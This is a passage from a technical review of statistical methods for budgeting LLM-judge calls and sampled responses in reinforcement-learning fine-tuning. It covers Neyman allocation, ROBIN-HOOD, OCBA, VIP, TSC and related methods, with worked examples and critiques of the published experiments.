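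The difference is large even with two responses, as in the earlier example of 40 calls for responses with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3.

| Rule | Calls (steady, noisy) | Largest variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20, 20 | 0.0045 | 0.005 |
| In proportion to standard deviation | 10, 30 | 0.0030 | 0.004 |
| In proportion to variance | 4, 36 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

Uniform allocation would need 72 calls to reduce the largest variance to 0.0025. However, the third rule always has the same total variance as uniform allocation, which is $K\sum_i\sigma_i^2/B$ when K responses share B calls. So a trainer who picks the rule for the wrong aim can lose the whole benefit of adapting.

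Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, put both rules into one formula. They measure the overall error by adding up the p-th powers of the individual errors, so a larger p puts more weight on the worst ones. With a single judge, the best number of calls is proportional to

$$\left(\sigma_i^2\right)^{p/(p+2)}$$

For p = 2 this is the standard deviation, and it approaches the variance as p goes to infinity. For p = 1, which sums the absolute errors, the example splits into 13 and 27 calls.

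For GRPO and RLOO, the natural aim is to reduce total variance, but the scores don't all matter equally. In RLOO, an error in the score of response $j$ shifts the update in proportion to $g_j - \bar g$, where $g_j = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j|x)$ and $\bar g$ is the average of these gradients over the group. The length of that vector is therefore the weight $w_j$ in Neyman's rule. Noise in a response's score has little effect on the update if the response's gradient is close to the group average.

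Yagubyan's repeated verdicts give a rough estimate of how many fewer calls these rules would need. On half of the tasks, about 3% of the verdicts went against the majority, compared with about 24% on the other half. If every task had the average rate for its group, Neyman allocation would need about 15% fewer calls than uniform allocation for the same total variance. The third rule would need about 41% fewer than uniform allocation for the same largest variance. Both figures assume that the trainer already knows which tasks are noisy.

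### ROBIN and ROBIN-HOOD

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives two algorithms for keeping the largest error small. One of them, ROBIN, is for known variances and gives each new call to the response with the largest $\sigma_i^2/m_i$, whose average is currently the least certain.

In the example above, each response first gets one call, which leaves the ratio at 0.01 for the steady response and 0.09 for the noisy one. The noisy response then gets the next eight calls, which bring its ratio down to 0.01. From then on it gets about nine calls for every one the steady response gets. After 40 calls in total, the steady response has received 4 and the noisy one 36.

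With K responses and B calls, ROBIN keeps every average within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{B}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

of the judge's true average, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the noise has no heavier tails than a normal distribution. The same argument for uniform allocation gives K times the largest variance in place of the sum. ROBIN therefore helps most when a few responses are much noisier than the rest, and not at all when they are all equally noisy.

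ROBIN-HOOD is for unknown variances, and works as follows.

1. Judge every response $t_0$ times.
2. Estimate each response's variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$ from its scores so far, and replace it with a deliberately high figure, $$V_i = \frac{\hat\sigma_i^2}{1-\sqrt{4\ln(4KB/\delta)/m_i}}$$
3. Give the next call to the response with the largest $V_i/m_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then report the average of all the calls on each response.

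The value in step 2 is an upper confidence bound, like the one Ye and colleagues use for human checks. Saha and colleagues prove that with $t_0 = 16\ln(4KB/\delta)$ and normal noise, $V_i$ is very likely to lie between the true variance and three times that variance. Each response then gets at least a third of the calls ROBIN would give it, and the error bound is the same as ROBIN's except for constants and a slightly larger logarithm.

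### The test on HelpSteer2

Saha and colleagues tested both algorithms on 1,000 prompt-response pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-4.1 nano each rated every pair 30 times on each attribute. Each time an algorithm called a judge, it received one of the 30 stored ratings at random.

With 50,000 calls, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error was 16% to 36% lower than under uniform allocation, depending on the judge and the attribute. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, it was 0.265, compared with 0.413 for uniform allocation with the same budget and 0.291 with 100,000 calls. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method saves about half the budget. That is fair as an average, but ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 calls beat uniform allocation with 100,000 in only four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute.

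The advantage was smaller at 100,000 calls, between 4% and 29%, and ROBIN-HOOD fell further behind ROBIN. For Llama's helpfulness ratings, the largest error was 0.265 with uniform allocation, 0.255 with ROBIN-HOOD and 0.203 with ROBIN.

All these runs began with a warm-up of 20,164 calls, or about 20 per pair, during which ROBIN-HOOD allocates calls uniformly. With 1,000 pairs, 50,000 calls and $\delta$ = 0.007, the theorem would require a warm-up $t_0$ of about 385 calls per pair, which adds up to more than seven times the whole budget. Saha and colleagues instead set $t_0$ to $4\ln(1/\delta)$ and chose $\delta$ because it worked well across their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover the results.

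The choice of $\delta$ matters a lot. With $\delta = 0.07$, the warm-up took only 10,807 calls, but the largest error then stopped falling, and by 50,000 calls it was about the same as under uniform allocation. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the upper bound on the variance failing more often when $\delta$ is high.

The form of the bound may be part of the problem. $V_i$ is a multiple of the estimated variance, so if all the warm-up scores for a response are identical, $V_i$ is zero and the response never gets another call. For example, if a judge gives a response 5 points nine times out of ten and 1 point otherwise, its true average is 4.6, but there is a 31% chance that eleven warm-up calls all return 5. The estimate then stays at 5 however large the budget is. With 20 warm-up calls, the probability is still 12%. Among a thousand pairs, a few like this are enough to keep the largest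 error from shrinking.

Such a warm-up is rarely practical in a training run. A step with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt has 256 responses, so 20 calls each would take 5,120 calls before any adaptation began. The next step has new responses, so the trainer can't reuse the estimates. A shorter warm-up gives very unreliable estimates, because a variance estimated from two calls has a relative standard error of about 140%.

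Saha and colleagues suggest predicting the variance from features such as the prompt's complexity or the answer's length, but they haven't tested this. This approach looks more promising for training, because a pilot of a few hundred calls could then cover many training steps.

### Bias from reusing the warm-up scores

ROBIN-HOOD's final averages include the same scores that determined where the later calls went, and this can introduce a bias. Take a judge that passes a response 90% of the time. The trainer calls it twice, stops if the verdicts agree, and makes two more calls if they don't. The two verdicts are both passes with probability 0.81 and both fails with probability 0.01. In the remaining 18% of cases the average over four calls is 0.7 on expectation, because one pass and one fail are joined by two new verdicts. The overall expected average is

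$$0.81 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 + 0.18 \times 0.7 = 0.936$$

instead of 0.9. By symmetry, a response with a true pass rate of 10% gets an average of 0.064. The procedure makes responses look more clear-cut than they are, and using more prompts doesn't help. There is no such bias when the scores are normally distributed, since the average and the variance of a normal sample are independent.

Lee and colleagues avoid the bias by using the first round of judge calls only to estimate variances and calculating the final scores from new calls. This discards the first round's information about quality, which is a large loss when there are only a few calls per response. Predicting the variance from features also avoids the bias, because the number of calls is then fixed before the judge scores the response.

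### Several judges with different prices

A trainer often has a choice between a cheap, noisy judge and an expensive, steadier one. Lee and colleagues presented a rule for this at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Let judge j cost $c_j$ per call and have variance $\sigma_{ij}^2$ on response i. Spending an amount A on that judge buys $A/c_j$ calls, so the average has variance

$$\frac{c_j\sigma_{ij}^2}{A}$$

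The best judge for a response is therefore the one with the lowest product of cost and variance, and mixing judges has no benefit unless two tie. Each response then receives a share of the money proportional to $(c_j\sigma_{ij}^2)^{p/(p+2)}$, where $j$ is the best judge for that response.

For example, suppose a small judge costs 1 cent and has a standard deviation of 6 points on an easy response, while a large judge costs 10 cents and has a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying cost by variance gives 36 for the small judge and 40 for the large one, so the small judge is slightly better value. On a harder response, the standard deviations might be 10 and 2.5. The products are then 100 and 62.5, so the large judge is better value.

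Lee and colleagues' algorithm for unknown variances, Est-IVWE, first calls every judge $N_0$ times on every response. It then adds a margin $\tau$ to each estimated standard deviation and uses the rule above with these larger values to allocate the rest of the budget. Because it adds the margin instead of multiplying by it, a response whose first scores all agree can still get more calls. For large budgets, the leading term of the error bound is the same as if the variances were known. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

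These guarantees need a very large number of calls. The margin is

$$\tau = R\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_0-1}\ln\frac{4KJ}{\delta}}$$

where R is the range of the scores, K the number of responses and J the number of judges. For 256 responses, three judges, scores from 0 to 1, $\delta$ = 0.05 and 20 calls per judge and response, $\tau$ is about 1.08. No score between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the margin swamps the estimates. Est-IVWE would spread its calls fairly evenly over the responses, and a judge that costs more than about 2.2 times as much as another would never be chosen, however steady it was. It would take about 2,200 calls per judge and response to bring $\tau$ down to 0.1. A variant for normally distributed scores leaves out the margin. It did at least as well in the experiments, although its guarantee doesn't apply to scores with a fixed range.

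In the experiments with real judges, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and Qwen rated HelpSteer2 responses. Est-IVWE had lower errors than uniform allocation for all four attributes. But all three judges had the same price, and Lee and colleagues kept only the responses on which the judges' most common scores agreed. They tested unequal prices only on synthetic data. The hardest case there was the realistic one, in which worse judges are cheaper. The judges' products of cost and variance are then close together, so it takes more calls to find the lowest. Choosing the wrong judge also does less harm in that case, because the judges are nearly equally good value.

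A more serious limitation is that the rule assumes every judge is right on average. On HelpSteer2 the errors levelled off above zero, possibly because the judges' averages differed from the consensus scores. A judge at temperature zero can have almost no variance between repeats, so the rule would choose it for every response, however biased it was. The rule can also send responses in the same group to different judges, which is as harmful in training as rotating judges within a group. It would be safer to apply the rule to whole groups and to include each judge's error against human labels.

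### Finding the best response

Some training methods need only the best response in a group, either to imitate it or to use it as the preferred response in a pair. For these methods, judging a clearly bad response again is mostly a waste, even if its scores are noisy. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), a rule from 2000, takes this into account.

Let b be the best response and $\Delta_i$ the gap between its true average score and that of a rival i. After $m_b$ and $m_i$ calls, the difference between the two measured averages has variance $\sigma_b^2/m_b + \sigma_i^2/m_i$. The chance that the rival comes out ahead falls roughly as $e^{-D_i/2}$, where

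$$D_i = \frac{\Delta_i^2}{\sigma_b^2/m_b + \sigma_i^2/m_i}$$

With a large budget, nearly all mistakes involve the rival with the smallest $D_i$. It therefore pays to move calls to that rival from the others until all the $D_i$ are equal. OCBA simplifies the calculation by ignoring the best response's own noise at this point, which gives

$$m_i \propto \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}$$

A rival with twice the gap needs only a quarter of the calls.

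The best response needs more calls than this because it takes part in every comparison. One more call on rival i reduces the variance of a single comparison by about $\sigma_i^2/m_i^2$, while one more call on the best response reduces the variance of all of them by $\sigma_b^2/m_b^2$. Let $v_i$ be the value of reducing the variance in comparison i. At the optimum all calls are equally valuable, so $v_i\sigma_i^2/m_i^2$ is the same for every rival and equals $(\sigma_b^2/m_b^2)\sum_i v_i$. Eliminating the $v_i$ gives

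$$m_b = \sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq b}\frac{m_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

If four responses have true averages of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and equal noise, the last three trail the best by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. OCBA gives those three calls in the ratio 100 : 11.1 : 2.8, and gives the best response $\sqrt{100^2 + 11.1^2 + 2.8^2}$, or about 100.7, on the same scale. This splits a budget of 100 calls into about 47, 47, 5 and 1. Solving the equations without OCBA's simplification gives 48, 48, 3 and 1.

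In practice the trainer doesn't know the averages. The trainer usually starts with a few calls on each response, calculates the allocation from the current estimates, gives the next call to whichever response is furthest below its target, and repeats.

### What optimal allocations are worth on a small budget

The argument for OCBA assumes a large budget. The table below shows how likely the trainer would be to pick the wrong response in the example if a single call had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the trainer already knew the right allocation.

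| Allocation | Split of 100 calls | Wrong choice, 100 calls | Wrong choice, 400 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 12% | 0.9% |
| OCBA | 47, 47, 5, 1 | 9% | 0.07% |
| Halfway between the two | 36, 36, 15, 13 | 8% | 0.2% |

OCBA is clearly the best with 400 calls, but the compromise is slightly better with 100. A single call on the worst response is too few, because its score has about a 2% chance of beating the best response's average by luck. Uniform allocation would need 144 calls to match the compromise at 100.

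The kind of mistake also matters. Choosing the second-best response loses 0.1 points of quality, while choosing the worst loses 0.6. With 100 calls, the average loss is about 0.012 under uniform allocation, 0.024 under OCBA and 0.008 under the compromise. OCBA picks the best response more often than uniform allocation does but loses about twice as much quality, so it's a poor choice for a trainer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding bad responses.

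Having to learn the allocation during the experiment makes errors decline more slowly as the budget grows. When a planner knows the right allocation and fixes it in advance, the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of calls. In *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, Li and Wan (2026) prove that this chance still goes to zero, but more slowly than any exponential, for any procedure that has to estimate normal variances, always finds the best option eventually, and ends up with the optimal allocation.

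The reason is that a mediocre response can get a few high, nearly identical scores by chance. The procedure then ranks it best and estimates that its scores contain almost no noise, so it gives the response too few further calls to correct the mistake. If the estimated standard deviation s is tiny, the optimal allocation gives the response a share of the budget at most proportional to s. The lucky scores have to continue only for that small share of calls, and this is too likely for the error to fall exponentially.

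Knowing the variances removes the problem for normally distributed scores, unless two of the inferior options have exactly the same average. It does not remove the problem for pass-or-fail verdicts, where Li and Wan find the same slow decline with any number of options.

Their remedy is to keep a fixed share of the budget for equal allocation. A procedure might spend a share $1-\lambda$ equally on all options and use the rest to move towards the estimated optimum. For k options with equal variances and a small enough $\lambda$, the exponential rate is then approximately

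$$1 + \left(\frac k2 - 1\right)\lambda$$

times the rate for equal allocation alone. With eight responses, for instance, using 5% of the budget adaptively would raise the rate by about 15%, if 5% is small enough for the formula to hold. With two equally noisy responses there is nothing to gain, because equal allocation is already optimal. The formula also applies to pass-or-fail verdicts. How small $\lambda$ has to be depends on the unknown averages, so a trainer can't calculate it beforehand.

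Li and Wan also simulated three options with averages of 1, 0 and −0.5 and an unknown variance of 0.5. Their three mixed procedures divided half of each budget equally among the options and the rest adaptively. They report the negative logarithm of the error probability, divided by the number of calls. With 2,400 calls, this was about 0.21 for the mixed procedures, 0.17 for equal allocation and 0.22 for a planner who knew everything. It was close to zero for the same adaptive procedures without the equal half.

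These simulations measure rates at budgets where mistakes are already extremely rare. Even with the smallest budget, 50 calls, equal allocation would pick the wrong option only about twice in 100,000 runs. Li and Wan say that adaptive procedures often do well on finite budgets and that their own theory doesn't explain why. With eight responses and perhaps 30 calls, a trainer should judge every response a few times before dropping any, and shouldn't trust a low variance estimated from two or three scores.

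### The best response to each of many prompts

A training batch contains many such problems, because the trainer needs the best response to each prompt. Simulation researchers call this set of problems contextual ranking and selection. Du, Gao and Chen (2022), in *A Contextual Ranking and Selection Method for Personalized Medicine*, study it with patients and treatments instead of prompts and responses. Their simulation can run any treatment on any type of patient, just as a trainer can send any response to the judge.

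Accuracy can be defined as the average probability of a correct choice, weighted by how common each context is, as the probability of a correct choice in the worst context, or, most strictly, as the probability that all choices are correct at once. Du and colleagues prove that for a fixed allocation, the error under all three definitions falls at the same exponential rate, which depends only on the hardest comparison across all contexts. With a large enough budget, the same allocation is therefore best for all three.

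They can conflict when the budget is small. For example, suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, the noise is 0.3 per call, and the true gaps are 0.3 and 0.02.

| Calls on each response (easy prompt, hard prompt) | Correct on the easy prompt | Correct on the hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25 | 99.98% | 59% | 80% |
| 2, 48 | 84% | 63% | 73% |

Moving nearly all the calls to the hard prompt raises worst-prompt accuracy by 4 percentage points and lowers average accuracy by 6. This trade is also bad for training, because the two responses to the hard prompt are almost equally good and it hardly matters which one wins. Worst-prompt accuracy only makes sense as a goal if the trainer first sets a minimum quality gap worth detecting and ignores prompts whose responses differ by less.

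*Context-Dependent Ranking and Selection Under a Bayesian Framework* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2020) gives a step-by-step rule for the worst case. For each prompt, the rule compares the response with the highest estimated average to every other response, dividing the squared gap between the two estimated averages by the sum of their variances. The smallest ratio marks the least certain comparison in the batch. The rule then calculates how much one more call on each response would raise that smallest ratio if the estimated averages stayed the same, and the next call goes to the response that would raise it the most.

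In a synthetic test with ten contexts and ten options in each, this rule reached 80% worst-case accuracy with 2,000 samples. Equal allocation and two other methods, including a contextual version of OCBA, needed more than 2,800. The advantage was greater with 30 contexts and 30 options. Li and colleagues say their rule outperformed contextual OCBA because it is based on the effect of the next sample, while OCBA is based on proportions that are optimal only in the long run.

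The 2,000 samples again amount to 20 per option, but the noise in this test was about three times as large as the typical difference between options. In the invented pilot, judge noise had a standard deviation of 4.2 points and the responses to a prompt differed by about 6 points, so the pilot would need far fewer calls. The theory also assumes known variances, but Li and colleagues say that in practice one would use estimates, which brings back the danger that Li and Wan describe.

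### When the judge only compares pairs

Many judges only decide which of two responses is better, so the trainer has to choose which pairs to compare. The best response is the one that beats each of the others more than half the time. The trainer can therefore rule out a response that reliably loses to any other, even one that isn't the best.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, work out the best way to use such verdicts. Let p be the probability that an opponent beats the weaker option. Each comparison then provides an average amount of evidence

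$$d(p) = p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln(2(1-p))$$

that the opponent really is better. This is 0.02 for p = 0.6 and 0.37 for p = 0.9, so a one-sided comparison is about 18 times as informative as a close one. The optimal plan compares each weaker option only with the opponent that beats it most clearly, and makes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/d$.

For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. Of every 100 comparisons, the plan would use about 91 to compare A with B and 9 to compare B with C. It would never compare A with C, because B beats C more often than A does and so gives clearer evidence against C. If all the judge's preferences followed from a single underlying score for each option, every other option would lose most often to the best one, so all the comparisons would involve the best option.

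Hu and colleagues' algorithm, LLM-PO, estimates these probabilities as it goes. It keeps any pair from being compared far less often than the others, and it stops when the evidence for the current leader passes a threshold. In a synthetic test with 16 options, it found the best one almost every time after a few thousand comparisons. In another test, with 32 options described by six features each, it stopped after about 6,500 comparisons on average, while the other methods needed 15,000 to 23,000.

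The tests on a real language model, Llama-3 8B, were much smaller. They covered six combinations of system prompt and reasoning strategy on four simple tasks, such as counting objects, with at most 90 comparisons per task. LLM-PO clearly beat the alternatives on object counting and matched or beat them on the other tasks. The results provide little evidence about noisy AI judges, because most of the judging was done by rules that checked the answers against a reference, and a language model was used only when the rules couldn't decide.

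LLM-PO compares settings that a developer will use many times, which can justify thousands of comparisons. In online alignment, the trainer discards the responses after a single step. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so judging each pair once in both orders takes 56 calls. LLM-PO is therefore better suited to decisions that last for a whole training run, such as which system prompt to give the model.

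## Choosing which prompts receive more of the budget

The model learns much more per judge call from some prompts than from others. If it nearly always passes or nearly always fails a prompt, most groups of responses to that prompt end in ties. A trainer can sample more responses to some prompts or choose some prompts more often. Either way, the trainer has to predict the results for a prompt before generating and judging its responses.

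### Larger groups for uncertain prompts

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) presents a method called Variance-Informed Predictive allocation (VIP). An automatic check gives each response a reward of +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. VIP predicts the current model's success rate on each prompt, uses it to calculate how noisy that prompt's gradient will be, and chooses how many responses to generate for each prompt so that the total noise is as low as possible for a fixed number of responses overall.

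To turn the gradient into a single number, Nguyen and colleagues replace each response's gradient with its length $Z_j$, which they call the projected gradient. Under RLOO, a prompt then contributes

$$\tilde G = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)\,Z_j$$

to the update. This is the sample covariance between reward and gradient length. If the two are unrelated, its variance is the product of their variances divided by n − 1. A reward of ±1 with success rate p has variance 4p(1 − p), so

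$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde G) = \frac{4\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of the projected gradient. If $\sigma_Z^2$ is the same for every prompt, the total variance is lowest when prompt q gets

$$n_q = 1 + c\sqrt{p_q(1-p_q)}$$

responses, with c chosen to use up the budget. This is Neyman allocation after setting aside one response per prompt. VIP also sets a minimum of at least three responses and a maximum, rounds the results down, and gives each leftover response to the prompt whose variance it would reduce most.

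For three prompts and 30 responses, the rule works out as follows.

| Success rate | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Exact allocation | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 15.4 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 5.0 | 5 |

The total variance is 18% lower than with ten responses each, and uniform allocation would need 36 responses in total to match it. But the prompt with a 2% success rate has a 90% chance of a tie, up from 82% with ten responses. The formula gives the same allocation for p and 1 − p, so a prompt on which the model misbehaves 2% of the time would also get only five responses. Safety training would need a higher floor for such prompts.

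VIP predicts success rates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown value from known values at nearby points, which here are prompt embeddings of 384 numbers each. Every prediction starts at 50%, or log-odds of 0. After each step, VIP converts the observed success rates to log-odds and moves its predictions for similar prompts in the same direction. Suppose the model passes one prompt 7 times out of 8, which gives log-odds of ln 7 = 1.95. The prediction for a prompt with a similarity of 0.6 moves from 0 to 0.6 × 1.95 = 1.17, or a success rate of 76%. For a prompt with a similarity of 0.1, it moves only to 55%.

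VIP treats the latest observed success rate as exact, however few responses it comes from. If the model fails a prompt three times out of three, the predicted rate drops almost to zero, and the prompt gets the minimum number of responses next time unless results on similar prompts raise the prediction again. A model with a true success rate of 30% on a prompt has about a one-in-three chance of failing all three times.

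### How well VIP worked

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on DAPO-Math-17k, sampling an average of 8 or 16 responses per prompt. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and sampled 32 responses to each problem. They measured average accuracy, the accuracy of the majority answer, and the share of problems with at least one correct response.

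VIP beat uniform allocation in 60 of the 72 comparisons, tied in 3 and lost in 9. Average accuracy rose by about two points. In the worst loss, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 45% of AIME 2025 problems at least once with uniform allocation and 34% with VIP, a difference of about three problems. The other eight losses were 3.2 points or less. In a separate experiment that trained a model to use a search tool, VIP raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7.2 points in all four comparisons.

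VIP's true benefit is hard to estimate because the uniform baselines vary so much. With eight responses per prompt, RLOO's advantages are exactly 8/7 times those of Dr. GRPO (GRPO without the division by the standard deviation), so the two should train nearly identical models. Yet with uniform allocation, the smallest model solved 34.6% of AIME 2024 problems at least once after training with Dr. GRPO, and only 18.3% after training with RLOO. VIP raised the RLOO figure to 30.6% and lowered the Dr. GRPO figure to 33.6%. Even a rule that did the opposite of VIP, giving more responses to prompts with less variance, raised the RLOO figure to 25.8%. Part of VIP's apparent gain therefore probably comes from baseline runs that scored low by chance.

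The derivation also assumes that reward and gradient length are unrelated and that $\sigma_Z^2$ is equal across prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tested both assumptions on 600 questions with 16 responses each and found no significant violation, which supports them but doesn't prove them. Under the first assumption, the expected value of $\tilde G$ is zero, so the formula describes only the noise in a prompt's gradient and not how much the model learns from the prompt.

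### Choosing prompts before generating responses

A trainer can also keep the group sizes equal and change which prompts enter the batch. Koyluoglu (2026) does this in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* with TSC, a method that learns which kinds of prompts currently produce mixed rewards and draws most of the batch from them.

Before training, the model answers every prompt eight times, and TSC sorts the prompts into nine bins by the number of correct answers. It tracks two numbers per bin: an estimated reward spread, meaning the standard deviation of scores within one group of responses, and a variance that shows how uncertain this estimate is. To fill each place in a batch, TSC draws a random value for every bin from a normal distribution with the estimate as its mean and that variance, then takes a random prompt from the bin with the highest value. This method, called Thompson sampling,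 mostly picks bins with a high estimated spread but sometimes tries bins with uncertain estimates.

After the model's responses are scored, TSC moves the bin's estimated spread towards the observed spread. Each bin starts with an estimate of 0.30 and a variance of 0.01, while a single group's spread has a variance of 0.0356. The first observation therefore gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0356), or about 22%. If the scores in that group are all tied, the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.23.

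Reward spread is a natural target because, for right-or-wrong rewards under GRPO, it is proportional to the total size of the group's advantages. A group of eight responses has a spread of 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is, so the first group's advantages are about one and a half times as large in total.

Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 mathematics problems for 250 steps, trying ten combinations of prompts per step and responses per prompt. Koyluoglu tested both uniform sampling and TSC in each combination, with at least three learning rates per method and two runs at each rate, for 168 runs in total. The best accuracy on held-out problems was 41.6% with uniform sampling and 42.9% with TSC, up from 37.5% before training.

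Those two results come from different batch shapes. With the same shape, TSC was ahead in seven of the ten cases, by 0.64 points on average. The table shows the results for 64 and 128 responses per step.

| Prompts × responses per prompt | Uniform sampling | TSC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 4 | 40.48 | 41.12 | +0.64 |
| 8 × 8 | 40.24 | 42.25 | +2.01 |
| 4 × 16 | 41.64 | 41.31 | −0.33 |
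| 32 × 4 | 40.87 | 42.94 | +2.07 |
| 16 × 8 | 41.43 | 42.30 | +0.87 |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45 | 42.25 | +0.80 |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59 | 42.53 | +0.94 |

Uniform sampling does best with few prompts and many responses to each, because it can avoid ties only by using large groups. TSC already avoids most ties, so it can use small groups and more prompts. TSC shows no benefit at 4 × 16 but a gain of two points at 32 × 4, so testing only one of these configurations could mislead. Single comparisons are also noisy, since a difference between two-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

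The learning rate matters just as much. Across the batch shapes where both methods used a rate of $10^{-5}$, TSC's average gain was 0.26 points, and at $2\times10^{-5}$ it was 1.31. For the 8 × 8 batch shape, TSC's best learning rate was eight times that of uniform sampling. The studies of VIP and the other allocation rules tested far fewer settings, so their gains could depend on the settings they used.

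TSC removed between 55% and 96% of zero-variance groups, but the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The gain was larger when the prompts in a step came from a wider mix of bins (correlation 0.88). But when Koyluoglu forced TSC to use a wider mix, accuracy improved much less than this correlation predicted, so the cause of the gain is still unclear. Doubling the size of the adapter (the small set of extra parameters that training adjusts) cut the gain at 8 × 8 from 2.01 points to 0.48.

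### What the preparation costs

Sorting the problems into bins took 303,760 responses, about 19 times as many as an entire training run at 8 × 8 uses. An automatic answer checker can score them for almost nothing, but an AI judge at one cent per call would add about $3,000 to a run that otherwise needs $160 of judging. That cost is reasonable only if many runs share the same bins or the trainer can estimate difficulty more cheaply.

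A simpler method is to drop the problems that the untrained model always or never solved. At 8 × 8, this gave an accuracy of 41.2%, about halfway between uniform sampling and TSC, but it needs the same preparation as TSC. DAPO, a popular training method, needs no preparation. It generates and scores groups as usual, discards those whose scores are all tied, and continues until the batch is full. It reached 42.5%, slightly above TSC, but used 34,280 responses, compared with 16,000 for TSC.

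Koyluoglu also tested TSC with AI judges, by training a research agent to write financial reports that a language model graded against a rubric. Only 1.1% of groups were tied, and reward spread hardly varied between bins (0.07 for the hardest and 0.11 to 0.13 for the rest), so TSC had little basis for favouring some prompts over others. It scored 62.8% after 1,280 reports, while uniform sampling scored 63.2% after 2,816. But each method was run only once, the difference between the scores was well within the margin of error, and further training with TSC did not improve its score. This test is the closest of these to online alignment, and it gives only weak support for choosing prompts by their reward spread.

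### More responses where the rewards agree

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRoll-GRPO, which gives the most responses to prompts whose rewards nearly always agree, whereas VIP gives those prompts the fewest. AdaRoll-GRPO tries to maximize the smallest reward variance of any prompt in the batch. That minimum is zero if even one prompt's responses all have the same reward, so the method samples extra responses to such prompts to find one with a different reward.

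AdaRoll-GRPO allocates one response at a time. It begins each step by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s passes in m responses, it estimates the chance that the next response passes as (s + 1)/(m + 2). It then looks up the best prompt to sample next in a table that covers every possible set of results. The table is calculated before training by working backwards from the last response in the budget.

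Across 14 model-dataset combinations, AdaRoll-GRPO improved accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 0.2 to 11.2 points, with an average of 4.2. However, Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose this objective from six candidates by comparing accuracy on the test sets, which probably inflates the gains. The table also grows so fast with the number of prompts that they trained their 8-billion-parameter model on only four prompts at a time. In safety training, the method would generate extra responses to prompts on which the model has behaved well so far, which is a sensible way to look for rare failures.

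Choosing the best of several responses leads to a similar rule. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives an example with two prompts, where a response succeeds 95% of the time on one and 5% on the other. With 25 responses to each, the model solves an average of 1.72 prompts. If it samples ten responses to each and then uses the other 30 on whichever prompt is still unsolved, the average rises to 1.87. Each prompt needs only one success, so more responses to the easy prompt add nothing once it is solved.

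### Choosing prompts by their effect on other data

A prompt can produce large, varied rewards without improving the model on its intended task. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with L2RR, a method that checks after each update whether each training prompt's gradient points in a direction that would improve results on a small held-out set of problems from the target task. L2RR then raises the probability of drawing prompts that help and lowers it for prompts with several ties in a row. Within a batch, it also samples larger groups of responses for prompts with more influence on this check.

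In all six combinations of model and training set, L2RR's average score on six mathematics tests was 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the best competitor's. Each score was an average of five runs. With the smallest model and one of the training sets, L2RR reached 50.3% with 3.0 million responses, while DAPO reached 47.7% with 7.6 million. In a separate test on that setup, choosing prompts uniformly lowered L2RR's score by 2.0 points, and using equal group sizes lowered it by 1.6. However, L2RR's held-out problems came from the same tests that measured the final scores, which gave it an advantage because the other methods used those problems only to choose when to stop.

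The same idea might help with a biased judge. If people labelled the held-out set, L2RR would favour prompts where training on the judge's verdicts moves the model toward what people want, and avoid those where it moves the model away. So far, L2RR has only been tested with automatic answer checking.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts for DPO by their preference variance (PVar). A reward model scores several responses to a prompt, and $\operatorname{sigmoid}(r_i - r_j)$ estimates the probability that response i beats response j. PVar is the variance of this probability across pairs. It is zero if all the responses have the same score and can't exceed 0.25.

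Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most proportional to the cube root of its PVar. A prompt with a low PVar therefore can't have much effect on training, but a high PVar doesn't guarantee a large effect. The bound is also loose. If a score gap shrinks from 4 to 0.5, PVar falls from 0.232 to 0.015, but the bound falls only by a factor of 2.5.

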